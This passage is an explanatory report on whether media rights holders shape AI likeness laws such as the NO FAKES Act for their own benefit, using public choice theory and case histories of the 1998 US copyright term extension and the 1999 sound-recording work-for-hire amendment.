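# Media and entertainment rights holders and the making of AI likeness, content and safety rules

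## The question, and five ways to test it

Generative AI can copy a person's voice or face so closely that listeners and viewers mistake the copy for the real thing. Lawyers call such a copy a digital replica, and a realistic fake image, recording or video of a real person is commonly called a deepfake. Legislators in the United States and Europe have responded with laws against making or spreading these copies without consent, which they usually present as protection for individuals. Record labels, film studios and their trade associations are among the most active supporters. These companies are rights holders, meaning people or companies that own or control a copyright or a right in someone's voice or likeness. Most are also incumbents, large established firms whose income depends on such rights. This raises the question of whether they shape the laws to suit themselves, and whether the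 laws then protect people less well.

The clearest current case is the NO FAKES Act, a bill before the US Congress that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved unanimously on June 18, 2026. Senator Chris Coons of Delaware, one of its two lead sponsors, said that everyone deserves to own their voice and likeness, "no matter if you're Taylor Swift or an 8th grader in Wilmington." *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), published the same day by Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, lists the endorsers. They include the Recording Industry Association of America, the three major record companies (Universal, Warner and Sony), the Motion Picture Association and Disney. OpenAI, IBM, YouTube and TikTok also endorsed the bill, although some of them run the tools that make replicas or the sites that carry them. RAINN, a charity that works against sexual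 violence, endorsed it too.

Record companies earn their money from artists under contract, and an eighth grader in Wilmington is probably not one of them. The harm may be so widespread that everyone from a rape charity to a film studio wants it stopped, or the eighth grader's case may be winning sympathy for a law that mainly serves somebody else. The list of endorsers fits both explanations.

### The legal terms

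Copyright gives the author of a book, song, film or recording the exclusive right to copy and sell it for a limited time, usually the author's life plus seventy years in the United States. *Public Choice Theory, the Constitution, and Public Understanding of the Copyright System* (Schuster, 2018) describes copyright as an exchange: the author gets a temporary monopoly as an incentive to create, and the public gets free use of the work afterwards. Copyright does not cover a voice, because a voice is not a work. A label that owns a recording can stop people from copying it, but a new song in a cloned voice may not copy any recording.

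The right of publicity comes closer. It lets a person control the commercial use of their name, image or voice, and it exists mostly in state law. According to the article *No Fakes Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki, the United States has no federal version, and the states differ, especially on digital replicas and on whether the right survives death. The 2025 text of the No Fakes Act defined a digital replica as a new, computer-generated and highly realistic representation that people can readily identify as a particular individual's voice or appearance. *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice* (Donaldson, 2026) reports that the bill would give every individual a new federal intellectual property right over such replicas. Because owners can license property, the right in a person's voice may end up being enforced by a company instead of that person.

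Most likeness laws also have to deal with the websites where replicas appear, and for this legislators borrow notice and takedown from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. Someone complains to a platform that a post violates a right, and the platform removes the post, usually before any court has looked at the complaint. Platforms comply because the act also offers a safe harbour, under which a host that follows the set steps does not owe damages for what its users upload. A platform therefore risks much more by leaving an unlawful post online than by deleting a lawful one by mistake. The NO FAKES Act has its own removal duty, and IPWatchdog's *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* (2026) quotes its deadline, "as soon as is technically and practically feasible for that provider."

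### Why ten firms can outlobby 300 million people

Public choice theory studies politics on the assumption that legislators, voters and lobbies respond to their own incentives, as buyers and sellers do. Its best-known result about lobbying comes from the economist Mancur Olson. *The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) argued that large groups usually do not band together to pursue a common interest, even when every member would gain and knows it. Many social scientists had assumed that they would. If the group wins a better law, members benefit whether or not they contributed to the campaign, so each does best by letting the others contribute. Olson allowed for exceptions where someone can compel members to contribute or offer them a separate benefit for joining. A small group is more likely to act, because a single member may gain enough to make the effort worthwhile alone.

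Suppose a new rule would bring ten firms 10 million dollars each and cost 300 million people 50 cents each. The firms gain 100 million dollars and the public loses 150 million, so the country is 50 million dollars worse off. Suppose a successful lobbying campaign costs 5 million dollars. If the firms share the bill, each pays 500,000 dollars for a gain of 10 million. If nine of them refuse, the tenth can pay the whole bill and still gain 5 million dollars.

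A counter-campaign of the same size would cost each member of the public less than two cents. But collecting two cents from each of 300 million people would be expensive, and each of them has a reason not to contribute, since one contribution changes nothing. Contributing makes sense only when *p × g > c*, where *g* is what the contributor has at stake, *p* is how much the contribution raises the chance of success, and *c* is what it costs. For the citizen, *g* is 50 cents, which is less than the price of a stamp, so mailing a letter would not be worthwhile even if it were certain to defeat the rule. Economists call this pattern concentrated benefits and diffuse costs.

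George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, turned the idea into a theory of regulation in 1971. *The theory of economic regulation* claimed that an industry, as a rule, acquires regulation that is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Politicians need votes and money. A representative who turns down ten large industries gives all ten a reason to fund an opponent, while voters who each lose a little will not find it worthwhile to discover the loss.

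Stigler also explained why industries so often want rules rather than cash. New firms can enter an industry and claim a share of a subsidy, but a rule that keeps rivals out preserves the benefit for existing firms. Stigler's list of what an industry may seek included control over entry, restrictions on substitute products and price-fixing. He gave the example of Texas and Louisiana, which in the early 1930s set a lower weight limit for trucks that competed with the railways by serving two or more railroad stations than for trucks that served only one. An exclusive right in a voice has some of the same appeal for whoever controls it.

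Economists call this kind of spending rent-seeking, which means using resources to gain income through favourable rules rather than by producing more. The lobbyists' 5 million dollars in the example produces nothing that anyone can use. Capture is the related political charge that an organised group has bent a rule to its own benefit at the expense of the rule's stated aim. The idea is closely identified with Stigler, but Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the phrase "regulatory capture" never appears in his 1971 paper.

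Public choice theory, as described so far, leaves out the eighth grader. Bruce Yandle, an economist who reviewed proposed federal regulations in the 1970s, expected companies to oppose expensive rules and was surprised to find that some feared he would get rid of the rules. His *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) compared this with laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold illegal liquor, supported them because they closed the legal competition for the day. A politician could vote for the laws and mention only the Baptists. The two groups do not have to meet, and the Baptists can be sincere, which makes the comparison awkward for a coalition that includes both a charity for victims of sexual violence and a record company.

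### Where the theory goes wrong

Stigler's own evidence was thin. In his study of when states began licensing occupations such as barbers and dentists, more than half of the estimated effects were not statistically significant, and he claimed only "a modicum" of further support from comparing occupations.

The more serious objection is that the general claim is false. Cass Sunstein, who ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations from 2009 to 2012, raises this objection in an essay in *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022), by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues. He cites the 2014 rule requiring rearview cameras in new cars, which car makers fought strenuously and which was projected to cost more than 600 million dollars a year. Sam Peltzman, an economist who extended Stigler's theory, concedes in the same collection that industries often resist new regulation. He thinks the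 theory better explains what happens next, when the industry tries to influence a rule it could not prevent.

Large groups also organise more often than Olson's argument suggests. Oliver, in *Paradox of Group Size*, notes that Black Americans and women have built much larger movements in the United States than small constituencies have, since a large group contains more people who might give time or money. Ginsburg, in *Ways of Criticizing Public Choice*, cites Elinor Ostrom's research on a Turkish fishery as the kind of study needed to explain why people cooperate when the theory predicts they will free-ride. Olson also thought that small groups, such as particular industries, do well on questions that matter mainly to them but lose that advantage when an issue divides the country and other organised groups join in.

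The word "capture" is also hard to apply. The legal scholar Elhauge argued in *Does Interest Group Theory Justify More Intrusive Judicial Review* that nobody can call a group's influence excessive without first deciding what the right outcome would have been. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, a study of rulemaking at the US Food and Drug Administration, found that interest groups tended to call a rule captured when they had not got their way.

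The theory is still useful. Daniel Farber and Philip Frickey, who wrote *Law and Public Choice*, accept in a passage Schuster quotes that it "cannot support the sweeping empirical generalizations needed to justify grand theory", but they defend it as a guide to how a particular policy came about. Schuster uses it this way for copyright, where it fits unusually well because a few companies own valuable works, while the people who would benefit from free access are scattered across the population and some are not yet born. It fits likeness law less obviously, because some of the people that law protects have a great deal at stake individually.

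### How an industry can gain from a good law

If the example is changed so that every member of the public gains 50 cents, while the ten firms still gain 10 million dollars each, the firms will lobby just as hard as before. Their lobbying is evidence that they expect to profit, but not evidence about what happens to everyone else.

A company and the public might both gain from the same rule because the same misconduct may hurt both. When the sponsors introduced the current text of the NO FAKES Act in May 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn's office gave two examples of harm in *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026). In one, an anonymous producer released a song with cloned voices of the pop stars Drake and The Weeknd. In the other, police in Maryland charged a high school athletic director with faking a recording in which the school's principal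 appeared to make racist remarks. A record label has a financial interest only in the first case, but a single rule could cover both.

A useful rule can also burden a company's rivals more than the company. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives the example of drug approval, where the cost of proving that a drug is safe and effective burdens small innovators more than large firms. The requirement may still be worth having. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who studies drug regulation, shows that even an unbiased regulator can end up favouring older firms because it has more information about them.

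Carpenter and the historian David Moss therefore set a high standard of proof in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Anyone who alleges capture should give an account of the public interest that others could disprove, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry, and show that the industry intended the move and did enough to cause a good part of it. They also distinguish weak capture from strong. Let *B* be the benefits of a rule, *K* its ordinary costs and *C* the loss from special-interest influence. If *B − K − C* is still positive, capture is weak, and the sensible response is to repair the rule. If it is negative, capture is strong, and the public would be better off without the rule or with a replacement. For example, suppose a likeness law prevents 100 million dollars of harm at a cost of 30 million. The law is still worth keeping if a clause for the labels costs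 everyone else 20 million, but not if it costs 80 million.

The standard matters because plausible stories of capture can turn out to lack evidence. In 1927 US radio regulators refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, and later scholars blamed the established stations, which wanted less competition. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, report that a search of the record found essentially no evidence for this. Listeners and radio manufacturers had also supported the decision.

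### Five tests

Five questions adapt this standard to likeness laws. They apply to one provision at a time, because a single law can contain both a clause that victims asked for and one that a trade association wrote.

1. **Who asked for the provision, and who paid to promote it?** Lobbying records, testimony and successive drafts can answer this. A rights holder's name in the answer establishes motive and effort, and nothing more.
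2. **Who receives the right, or can sue?** Lawyers call the entitlement to bring a lawsuit standing. ArcaMax reports that Tennessee's 2024 likeness law protects music labels that have contracts with recording artists as well as the artists, and that the NO FAKES Act contains a similar provision.
3. **Who bears the cost?** It may fall on people who made the fakes, which is the point of the law. It may also fall on platforms, small software companies, or users whose parody disappears after a mistaken complaint.
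4. **Does the named harm fall?** The safety goal of a law is the harm it promises to reduce, such as sexual deepfakes, voice-clone fraud or impersonation. For recent laws the data often do not exist yet, and then the honest answer is that nobody knows.
5. **Would a law with only the stated aim contain the provision?** Remove the clause in imagination and ask whether the victim is any worse off. If not, the clause needs some other explanation.

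The last question is the best of the five at distinguishing a good law that pleases an industry from a law that somebody has skewed, but Elhauge's objection still partly applies. The question takes the law's aim from its sponsors, who can state more than one. The full name of the NO FAKES Act is the Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe Act. A label's right to sue fits the aim in that name, but it is hard to explain if the aim is to protect people like the eighth grader.

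### Misuse rules and developer rules

Likeness laws deal with the misuse of AI content, such as making or spreading a fake of someone without their consent. Safety rules for AI developers apply to the companies that build the underlying models, whether or not anyone's likeness is involved. For example, they may require a company to test a model for dangerous abilities before release or to report serious incidents.

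Politicians often treat likeness rules and broader AI rules as one subject. ArcaMax quotes Blackburn as saying that the country needs "one set of rules for AI" and that the NO FAKES Act is a critical part of it. The two also overlap in places. J.D. Tuccille of the libertarian magazine Reason objects that the bill would regulate the technology that can produce replicas as well as the replicas themselves.

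Rights holders also make a demand of developers that does not concern safety. The head of the National Music Publishers' Association endorsed the NO FAKES Act in May 2026 but said more was needed, including "protections against unlicensed training", which is the use of songs to build models without paying for them. A music publisher can lose money to voice clones and unlicensed training, but it has no more at stake than any other business in whether a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack. Its support for a likeness law is therefore a poor guide to what it will do when legislators consider rules on that risk.

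## The 1998 US copyright extension

Film studios and music companies were asking Congress for stronger rights in the name of individual creators long before anyone could clone a voice. The Copyright Term Extension Act of 1998 added twenty years to American copyrights. Critics call it the Mickey Mouse Protection Act because Disney's copyright in the first Mickey Mouse cartoon would otherwise have expired in 2003. It is probably the best-known alleged case of capture in copyright law. Enough time has passed to see what the industry did next, which is not yet true of any likeness law.

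### What Congress passed

Before the 1998 Act, copyright in a named author's work lasted for the author's life plus 50 years. Works made for hire, which employees create as part of their job and employers own, were generally protected for 75 years from publication. *Copyright Term Extension and Music Licensing* (Schrader, 1998), an analysis for Congress, sets out the new terms. Copyright in a named author's work now lasted for life plus 70 years, and the NO FAKES Act also limits rights after death to 70 years at most. Works made for hire were protected for 95 years from publication or 120 years from creation, whichever ends sooner, and works copyrighted before 1978 for a fixed 95 years.

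The extra years also applied to every copyright still in force. The copyright on a novel from 1923, which would have expired at the end of 1998, lasted until the end of 2018.

Congress passed the final bill in a day. On October 7, according to Eagle Forum (1998), a conservative group that opposed the bill, the Senate Judiciary Committee released it by unanimous consent, the full Senate passed it the same way and the House passed it by voice vote. The House had suspended its normal rules, limiting debate to twenty minutes a side, according to the Congressional Record's *Sonny Bono Copyright Term Extension Act* (1998). Neither a voice vote nor unanimous consent records who was in favour. President Clinton signed the bill on October 27.

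Eagle Forum thought the sponsors had hurried to avoid a debate, and complained that most witnesses at the only hearing, in 1995, stood to profit. By contrast, Stephen Carlisle, who writes about copyright for Nova Southeastern University, argued in *The Shocking Truth Behind the Passage of the Sonny Bono Copyright Extension!* (2015) that nobody objected because members saw sound reasons for the bill. The vote cannot show which explanation is right, because Olson's theory predicts that a law will also pass without objection if its costs are spread thinly among people who have never heard of it.

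### What Disney spent

The Los Angeles Times' *Disney Wins Big in Battle to Keep Company Icons* reports that years before the extension, Frank Wells, then Disney's president, asked the company's lawyers how to keep its early characters out of the public domain. Disney decided to fight for a new law only in 1996, after the European Union had lengthened its own copyrights and the company could present itself as defending American artists against a disadvantage abroad. Its lobbyist Preston Padden worked with Jack Valenti, the head of the Motion Picture Association of America, and arranged a meeting between Disney's chairman, Michael Eisner, and the Senate majority leader, Trent Lott.

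Several figures circulate for what this cost, and people often quote them as if they measured the same thing.

The smallest figure is $149,612. The Loop's *How Mickey Mouse evades the public domain* (2016) quotes it from the website Priceonomics as the amount Disney's political action committee, its fund for donations to candidates, gave to legislators considering the bill. It matches the total Eagle Forum reported in November 1998, which was made up of $95,805 for Democratic members of Congress and $53,807 for Republicans. It includes only the committee's direct cash contributions, not gifts in kind or personal donations, such as the $17,650 that Senator Patrick Leahy received from Eisner and 23 other Disney employees.

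ProMarket, a blog of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, gives larger figures in its summary of a case study by Jacob Hartmann, with $1.5 million for Disney's lobbying in 1997 and $800,000 for its political contributions over the 1997–98 campaign. ProMarket attributes the $800,000 to the same committee, but that figure cannot cover the same kind of money as the $149,612. It probably also includes donations to the parties or from employees.

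The $1.5 million went to lobbying, not campaigns. Companies report their federal lobbying as a total, without amounts for each bill, so the figure almost certainly includes other business. Disney had plenty of other business, since the film industry was also working on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act at the time.

*The Mouse That Ate the Public Domain* (Sprigman, 2002) gives a fourth figure, $6.3 million, for the 1997–98 campaign donations of a "Disney group" of studios, music labels and industry committees, not Disney alone. Carlisle traced a similar multimillion-dollar total for a "Disney Group" and found that it combined everything the film, television, radio and music businesses had given to all of Congress. It therefore included both broadcasters and music companies, which are often opponents.

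No figure isolates what was spent on the Act. Even combined, ProMarket's two figures total $2.3 million, a tiny fraction of what Disney had at stake. Analysts told the Los Angeles Times that the company would probably have lost at least a billion dollars in revenue within a few years if the law had been struck down.

Carlisle thinks the individual gifts were too small to buy anyone. According to CBS News' *Copyright Extension Bill OK'd*, Disney's largest donations to House members were $5,000 each, to the bill's sponsor, Howard Coble, and to Howard Berman. Lott, the majority leader, got $1,000 on the day he signed on as a co-sponsor. Carlisle is probably right that nobody can buy a majority leader for $1,000, but the public choice account does not depend on bribery. A meeting and some modest cheques may be enough when hardly anyone is paying for the other side. The same report shows that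 Time Warner gave more than Disney did to both Coble and Orrin Hatch, the bill's chief sponsor in the Senate.

### What twenty more years are worth

Copyright is supposed to encourage people to create, so the obvious question is how much encouragement the extra years provide. Seventeen economists, five of them Nobel laureates, answered it in a brief to the Supreme Court. They ranged from Kenneth Arrow to Milton Friedman, who disagreed about a great deal else. Akerlof, Arrow and colleagues (2002), in *The Copyright Term Extension Act of 1998*, relied on the fact that money is worth less the later it arrives. At an interest rate *r*, a dollar that arrives in *n* years is worth 1/(1 + *r*)ⁿ today. A dollar every year for *N* years is worth

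(1 − (1 + *r*)⁻ᴺ) / *r*

Suppose an author writes a book, lives another 30 years, and the book earns $1,000 every year until the copyright ends. Under the old law, it would earn royalties for 80 years. At 7 percent interest, those royalties would be worth about $14,220 on the day the author finished writing. The Act adds royalties for years 81 to 100, which would be worth about $47 on that same day, an increase of 0.33 percent.

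The result depends on the interest rate, but the gain stays small at any rate the economists thought plausible:

| Interest rate | Gain for an author's work (80 to 100 years) | Gain for a work made for hire (75 to 95 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.28% | 1.65% |
| 7% | 0.33% | 0.47% |
| 10% | 0.04% | 0.07% |

These percentages are high estimates because they assume that a book sells as well in its hundredth year as in its first. Even a copyright that never ended would add only another 0.12 percent at 7 percent interest.

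The extension was worth far more for old works. If a copyright was about to expire in 1998, the extra twenty years started at once, and receiving $1,000 a year for those twenty years was worth about $10,600 to the owner. That is 224 times what the same twenty years are worth to the author of a new book. The old book already exists, so the extra money cannot encourage anyone to write it.

Akerlof and colleagues argued that the Act's windfall would not lead owners to make more new work, because a studio with a promising project can borrow to make it, and a studio without one would do better to put the money elsewhere. The public pays monopoly prices for longer, and people who want to build on old material have to find its owners, some of whom may not know they own it. Sprigman pointed out that Disney itself had benefited from public-domain material. It made *Snow White* and *Pinocchio* from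 nineteenth-century stories, and released *The Jungle Book* a year after Kipling's copyrights expired.

The best reply to the brief was *Seventeen Famous Economists Weigh in on Copyright* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 2005). The two economists agreed that a longer term cannot encourage the creation of works that already exist, but thought the brief was too confident about its effect on new ones. They argued that if many people are just short of being able to write full-time, a tiny raise might produce a lot of extra books. This is possible, but they had no evidence that so many writers are in that position, and a raise of a third of one percent is a small incentive.

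Their argument about the care of old works is better. An owner can stop other people from spoiling a character. The film *The Grinch* (2000) cost more than $125 million, and a studio might not have risked that much if someone else could have put the Grinch in pornography or cigarette advertisements just before the release. They also warned against assuming that old books are worthless, since 54 percent of a sample of 91 best-sellers from the 1920s were still in print after 58 years.

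Two law professors, Christopher Buccafusco and Paul Heald, later tested whether works suffer without a copyright owner. Techdirt's *Do Bad Things Happen When Works Enter The Public Domain?* (2012) describes the fears they examined, including that overuse will wear works out or that bad versions will tarnish them. They compared audiobooks of best-selling novels from 1913 to 1922, which were already in the public domain, with audiobooks of best-sellers from the next ten years, which the Act had kept under copyright. The public-domain novels were more widely available as audiobooks, and listeners found professional recordings of the two groups similar in quality. The study covers novels, so it does not show what would happen to a cartoon character used in theme parks.

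The best evidence on price comes from an older extension, a British law of 1814 that lengthened copyright more for books by dead authors than for books by living ones. In *Dead Poets' Property* (2018), the economists Li, MacGarvie and Moser found that the price of dead authors' books rose substantially relative to that of living authors' books.

### Eldred v. Ashcroft

Eric Eldred published out-of-copyright books free on the internet, and the Act stopped him from adding books that would have entered the public domain in 1999 and after. His lawsuit reached the Supreme Court, where the law professor Lawrence Lessig argued it. The American Association of Law Libraries (2002) and more than ten other library, archive and history groups filed a brief in the case.

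The US Constitution lets Congress grant copyright for "limited Times" to promote progress. Eldred's side argued that extending old copyrights promotes nothing, and that a term Congress keeps lengthening is not really limited. They also said the Act restricted free speech.

The US Supreme Court upheld the Act by seven votes to two in *Eldred v Ashcroft* (2003). Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's majority opinion held that a copyright term can be limited even if Congress may later change it. She noted that Congress had also applied its earlier extensions to existing copyrights, so that owners of old and new works were treated alike. She found that it had rational grounds for doing so again, including the European term, and said the Court would not strike down a law for being unwise. She rejected the free speech challenge because copyright leaves ideas free for anyone to use and allows fair use,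 such as quotation for criticism.

Justice Stephen Breyer, who as a professor in 1970 had published a well-known article doubting the case for copyright, used the economists' figures in his dissent. A one percent chance of earning $100 a year for twenty years, starting 75 years from now, is worth less than seven cents today. He calculated that the new term gave owners more than 99.8 percent of the value of a copyright that never ends. In his view, a copyright extension fails if its important benefits are private, if it threatens the free expression that copyright is meant to serve, and if nothing in copyright's purpose justifies it. He thought this one met all three conditions. Justice John Paul Stevens also dissented, complaining that the ruling made Congress's copyright decisions practically unreviewable.

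Breyer's test is close to a legal test for capture, and the majority declined to apply anything like it. The ruling therefore gives little evidence about whether an industry had distorted the law. Before the ruling, the law professor Marci Hamilton considered the extension bad policy but thought Disney's side had the better legal argument (*Mickey Mouse Versus Wired Magazine*, 2002).

### The case for the Act

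The supporters' main argument was that a longer American term would bring in money from Europe. In 1993 the European Union adopted a term of life plus seventy years, effective from 1995. Under the "rule of the shorter term" in international copyright law, a country can stop protecting a foreign work once its copyright has ended at home. An American songwriter's work could therefore become free in France twenty years earlier than the work of a French songwriter who died on the same day. Akerlof and colleagues accepted that a longer American term would bring in money from European listeners, and Americans would not pay any of that money.

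This is a benefit, at least for the United States, and unlike the incentive argument, it explains why the Act extended existing copyrights as well as new ones. American songs that already existed would keep earning money in Europe only if Congress extended their copyrights.

Harmonization with European law explains the longer corporate term less well. Schrader notes that the European directive gave works copyrighted by companies 70 years, while American law already gave them 75 before Congress raised the term to 95. Breyer made the same objection in his dissent. Films are an exception because Europe measured their term by the lives of the people who made them, so American studios did have something to lose.

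Songwriters, as well as companies, supported the extension. Rosen (2025), in *The Steamboat Willie Smokescreen*, traces the American campaign to 1993 and to songwriters and their families working through ASCAP, the society that collects their royalties. Bob Dylan, Don Henley, Quincy Jones and Stephen Sondheim supported it by testimony or letter at the 1995 hearings. Sonny Bono, the congressman whose name is on the Act, had written "I Got You Babe" and would have gained from a longer term. Carlisle points out that Bono did not sponsor the first House bill in 1997 and died in January 1998, months before the law passed, but the Congressional Research Service's *Copyright Term Extension* (1998) lists another of that Congress's extension bills under his name.

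The Act did little for struggling songwriters, though there is little reason to doubt that these people meant what they said. In a statement in the Congressional Record (1998), a senator put the average songwriter's royalties at less than $5,000 a year and called the extension a significant benefit. Under the economists' assumptions, twenty more years of royalties at $5,000 a year are worth about $236 to someone writing the songs today. Heirs who owned old hits gained far more.

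Rosen uses this history to argue that critics have greatly exaggerated Disney's role, though he accepts that its lobbying "surely helped". The dates support him, since the songwriters were campaigning three years before Disney committed itself. Nova Southeastern University's copyright blog goes further and calls the whole story a myth, noting that Time Warner, Universal, Viacom, the big sports leagues and the estates of George Gershwin and Oscar Hammerstein also lobbied. This is good evidence against the claim that Disney bought itself a private law, but not against the charge that copyright owners as a group got a windfall at the public's expense, since the other lobbyists benefited too.

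### Why there was no second extension

Because critics believed Disney could get any copyright law it wanted, they expected it to seek another extension. EFF, a digital rights group, predicted in 2016 that Congress would extend copyright again before the copyright on the first Mickey Mouse cartoon expired. ProMarket advised its readers in 2017 not to count on seeing Mickey in the public domain. No such bill appeared. Works from 1923 entered the public domain on January 1, 2019, and *Steamboat Willie*, the 1928 Mickey Mouse cartoon, followed in 2024.

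The simplest version of the capture theory wrongly predicts another campaign, since the owners still had a lot to gain and the public's losses were as thinly spread as before. Nova Southeastern University's blog treats the lack of one as proof that the Mickey Mouse story was never true, but a company can win a favour once and later have reasons not to ask for another.

One reason is that the argument about Europe no longer applied. The European term was now also life plus seventy, so a longer American term would have earned nothing extra there. This left rights holders, the "bootleggers" in Yandle's terms, without the public-interest argument that his "Baptists" supply. Disney also had less to lose than before, because it had bought Pixar, Marvel and Lucasfilm and still held its Mickey Mouse trademarks, which do not expire as copyrights do.

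Rosen adds that the industry had come to care more about piracy on websites such as YouTube. When the US Copyright Office asked at the end of 2015 for comments on the safe harbour for platforms, it received more than 92,000. In Rosen's account, rights holders were still lobbying, but on an issue that mattered more to their income. Rosen suspects that talk of Mickey Mouse suits the platforms because it distracts from that issue.

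A better-informed public is probably not the explanation. For the 2018 article that applied public choice theory to copyright, Schuster surveyed American adults using a Google service that asks people a few questions before letting them read a website. Only 7.8 percent knew that the main goal of American copyright law is to encourage new works, rather than to reward authors for hard work or to make sure people own what they create. Random guessing among these three answers would be right a third of the time, so most people seem to have held a mistaken belief rather than guessed. Only 9.2 percent knew that all works eventually enter the public domain, and 44.1 percent knew that anyone can then use them freely.

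Schuster concludes that voters cannot object to losing something they do not know they have, and that because the courts will not intervene either, nobody is left to stop the next extension. The survey took place well after 1998, so it cannot show what voters knew then. The years since suggest that others besides informed voters could prevent an extension. Librarians and internet activists were few, but they knew what they were losing and had been organising against extension for twenty years.

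### The five tests

Songwriters' families were the first to ask for the extension, and large companies supplied much of the lobbying and money. Disney and Time Warner gave to members of Congress, as did the Motion Picture Association's committee, which gave $77,232 by Eagle Forum's count. Opponents organised too, but they could not match the companies' access. CBS News reports that the library association asked its 54,000 members to call their senators and representatives.

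The extra twenty years went to whoever owned the copyright, often not the person who had created the work. Congress partly corrected this for older works by letting authors or their heirs take back those years if they had not already used their right to cancel a pre-1978 contract. This did not cover works made for hire, which include most Hollywood films. Schrader reports that screenwriters, directors and performers had worried about their share of the new royalties. Congress gave them a statement encouraging the studios to negotiate.

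The extension mostly burdened readers, listeners and people who wanted to reuse old works. Bars and restaurants won a concession because the National Restaurant Association and its allies in Congress insisted on one. The Act exempted those smaller than 3,750 square feet from paying for the music on their radios and televisions, and songwriters lost that income. Libraries won a narrower exemption, which lets them copy a work in the last twenty years of its copyright if nobody is selling it normally and no copy is available at a reasonable price. The restaurants, whose allies could hold up the bill, got more than the libraries.

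The Act had no safety goal, so it has to be judged by the aims its supporters gave. It did end the shorter protection of American works in Europe. Heirs earned more if they owned works that still sold, but most did not own any. Akerlof and colleagues cite a Congressional Research Service sample of old copyrights whose owners had renewed them, in which 11 percent of the books, 12 percent of the music and 26 percent of the films still had commercial value in 1998. There is no good evidence that anyone wrote more because of the Act.

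A law with only those aims would probably have extended some old copyrights, because the European royalties depended on it, but it did not need to extend all of them automatically. The Congressional Research Service had studied a fee for owners who wanted the extra years, but nobody introduced a bill containing one in that Congress. Sprigman suggested asking owners to preserve a work in exchange for the longer term, for instance by depositing a digital copy in an archive. Either condition would have let the Gershwin estate keep collecting royalties abroad, while works whose owners did not think them worth the fee or effort would have entered the public domain on schedule.

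## Two industry defeats: the 1999 work-for-hire amendment and the 2012 anti-piracy bills

The industries that won the 1998 extension later lost twice. In 2000 recording artists forced the record labels to give up an amendment that Congress had already passed, and in 2012 internet companies and their users stopped two bills that the labels and film studios wanted.

### The right to take a recording back

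The Copyright Act of 1976 lets authors who signed away a copyright in 1978 or later cancel the transfer after 35 years. This gives a second chance to authors who made a bad bargain, such as an unknown singer who signed a poor contract before anyone could tell what the songs would be worth. Marybeth Peters, then head of the US Copyright Office, explained the rules to Congress in *Sound Recordings as Works Made for Hire* (2000). An author must give two to ten years' notice and has a five-year window in which to cancel. If a band of five signed one contract, three members must agree. The first cancellations could take effect in 2013.

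A label cannot avoid the termination right with a contractual waiver, but the right does not apply to works made for hire. These include employees' work and some commissioned work. A commissioned work qualifies only if both sides agree in writing that it is made for hire and it belongs to a category listed in the Act. Until 1999 the Act listed nine categories, including atlases, translations and contributions to collective works such as encyclopedias, but not sound recordings.

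Record contracts nearly always described recordings as works made for hire anyway. The labels' lawyers argued that an album is a collective work, so each track on it qualifies. Jay Cooper, a lawyer for the artists, said an album was more like a book with many chapters than an anthology. Two federal district courts had recently said that sound recordings did not fit any of the nine categories, but neither had examined the labels' argument in depth.

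### Four words in a satellite television bill

In November 1999 Congress added the words "as a sound recording" to copyright law's list of commissioned works that can be made for hire. Salon's *Four little words* (2000) describes how Margaret Cone, a lobbyist who often represented artists, found them on November 16 in the definitions section of a satellite television bill. Congress had folded that bill into a 1,740-page spending package, which the House passed two days later. President Clinton signed it on November 29.

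Salon reports that Mitch Glazier, chief counsel to the House subcommittee on copyright, inserted the words at the request of the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the labels' trade group. He told a few other congressional aides that the change was technical. No member of Congress sponsored it, and no committee held a hearing on it. By the following May, Glazier had gone to work for the RIAA. He became its chief executive in January 2019, a promotion Peoples had announced in *For the Record*.

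Members of Congress disputed the story that an aide had secretly added the amendment. Howard Coble, the subcommittee's chairman, said at a May 2000 hearing that two aides had raised it openly with all the staff negotiating the bill, several days before they finished, and that nobody objected (House Judiciary Committee, *United States Copyright Office and Sound Recordings as Work Made for Hire*, 2000). Bob Goodlatte, one of the negotiators, said he had known about the amendment and supported it. Howard Berman, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had thought it was a technical fix that artists wanted. He received a faxed letter of protest half an hour before the House vote.

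Berman also denied any bargain between the industry and members of Congress or their staff. The timing of Glazier's hiring cannot show that anyone agreed on it beforehand, although his new job does invite suspicion. There was less dispute that nobody had consulted the artists.

### The labels' explanation

The RIAA said the amendment grew out of a law against cybersquatting, the practice of registering a celebrity's name as a web address and demanding money for it. Artists including Don Henley of the Eagles had lobbied for that law. Because the law's draft referred to works made for hire, the RIAA argued that the definition of such works had to include sound recordings for the law to work for musicians. Congress later widened the draft, so the cybersquatting law did not need the amendment.

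Hilary Rosen, the RIAA's president, told the subcommittee that the labels had not thought the amendment necessary, since albums already qualified. When John Conyers, a Michigan Democrat, asked whether the RIAA had ever sought the change before, Rosen answered, "No, sir." Two months later the trade magazine Billboard reported that the RIAA's general counsel had written to the head of the Copyright Office in 1990, hoping to have sound recordings added to an earlier bill. Cary Sherman, the RIAA's general counsel in 2000, told Salon that the association "later learned of discussions we hadn't been aware of before." The labels may have asked in 1999 because of cybersquatting, but they had wanted the change for years.

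The labels had a better argument on the merits. A dozen people may be able to claim co-authorship of a recording, including the band, the producer and the backing musicians. Any co-author can license the work without the others' consent. A co-author who cancelled the transfer to the label could sell the recording to a competitor, and nobody could offer exclusive rights in it. Paul Goldstein, a Stanford law professor who testified for the RIAA, warned that a film producer who wanted an old song might have to trace the heirs of every co-author. Peters agreed that the labels had legitimate grounds for concern. Michael Greene, the head of the Recording Academy, which runs the Grammy Awards, replied that session musicians and engineers already sign away any claim to authorship.

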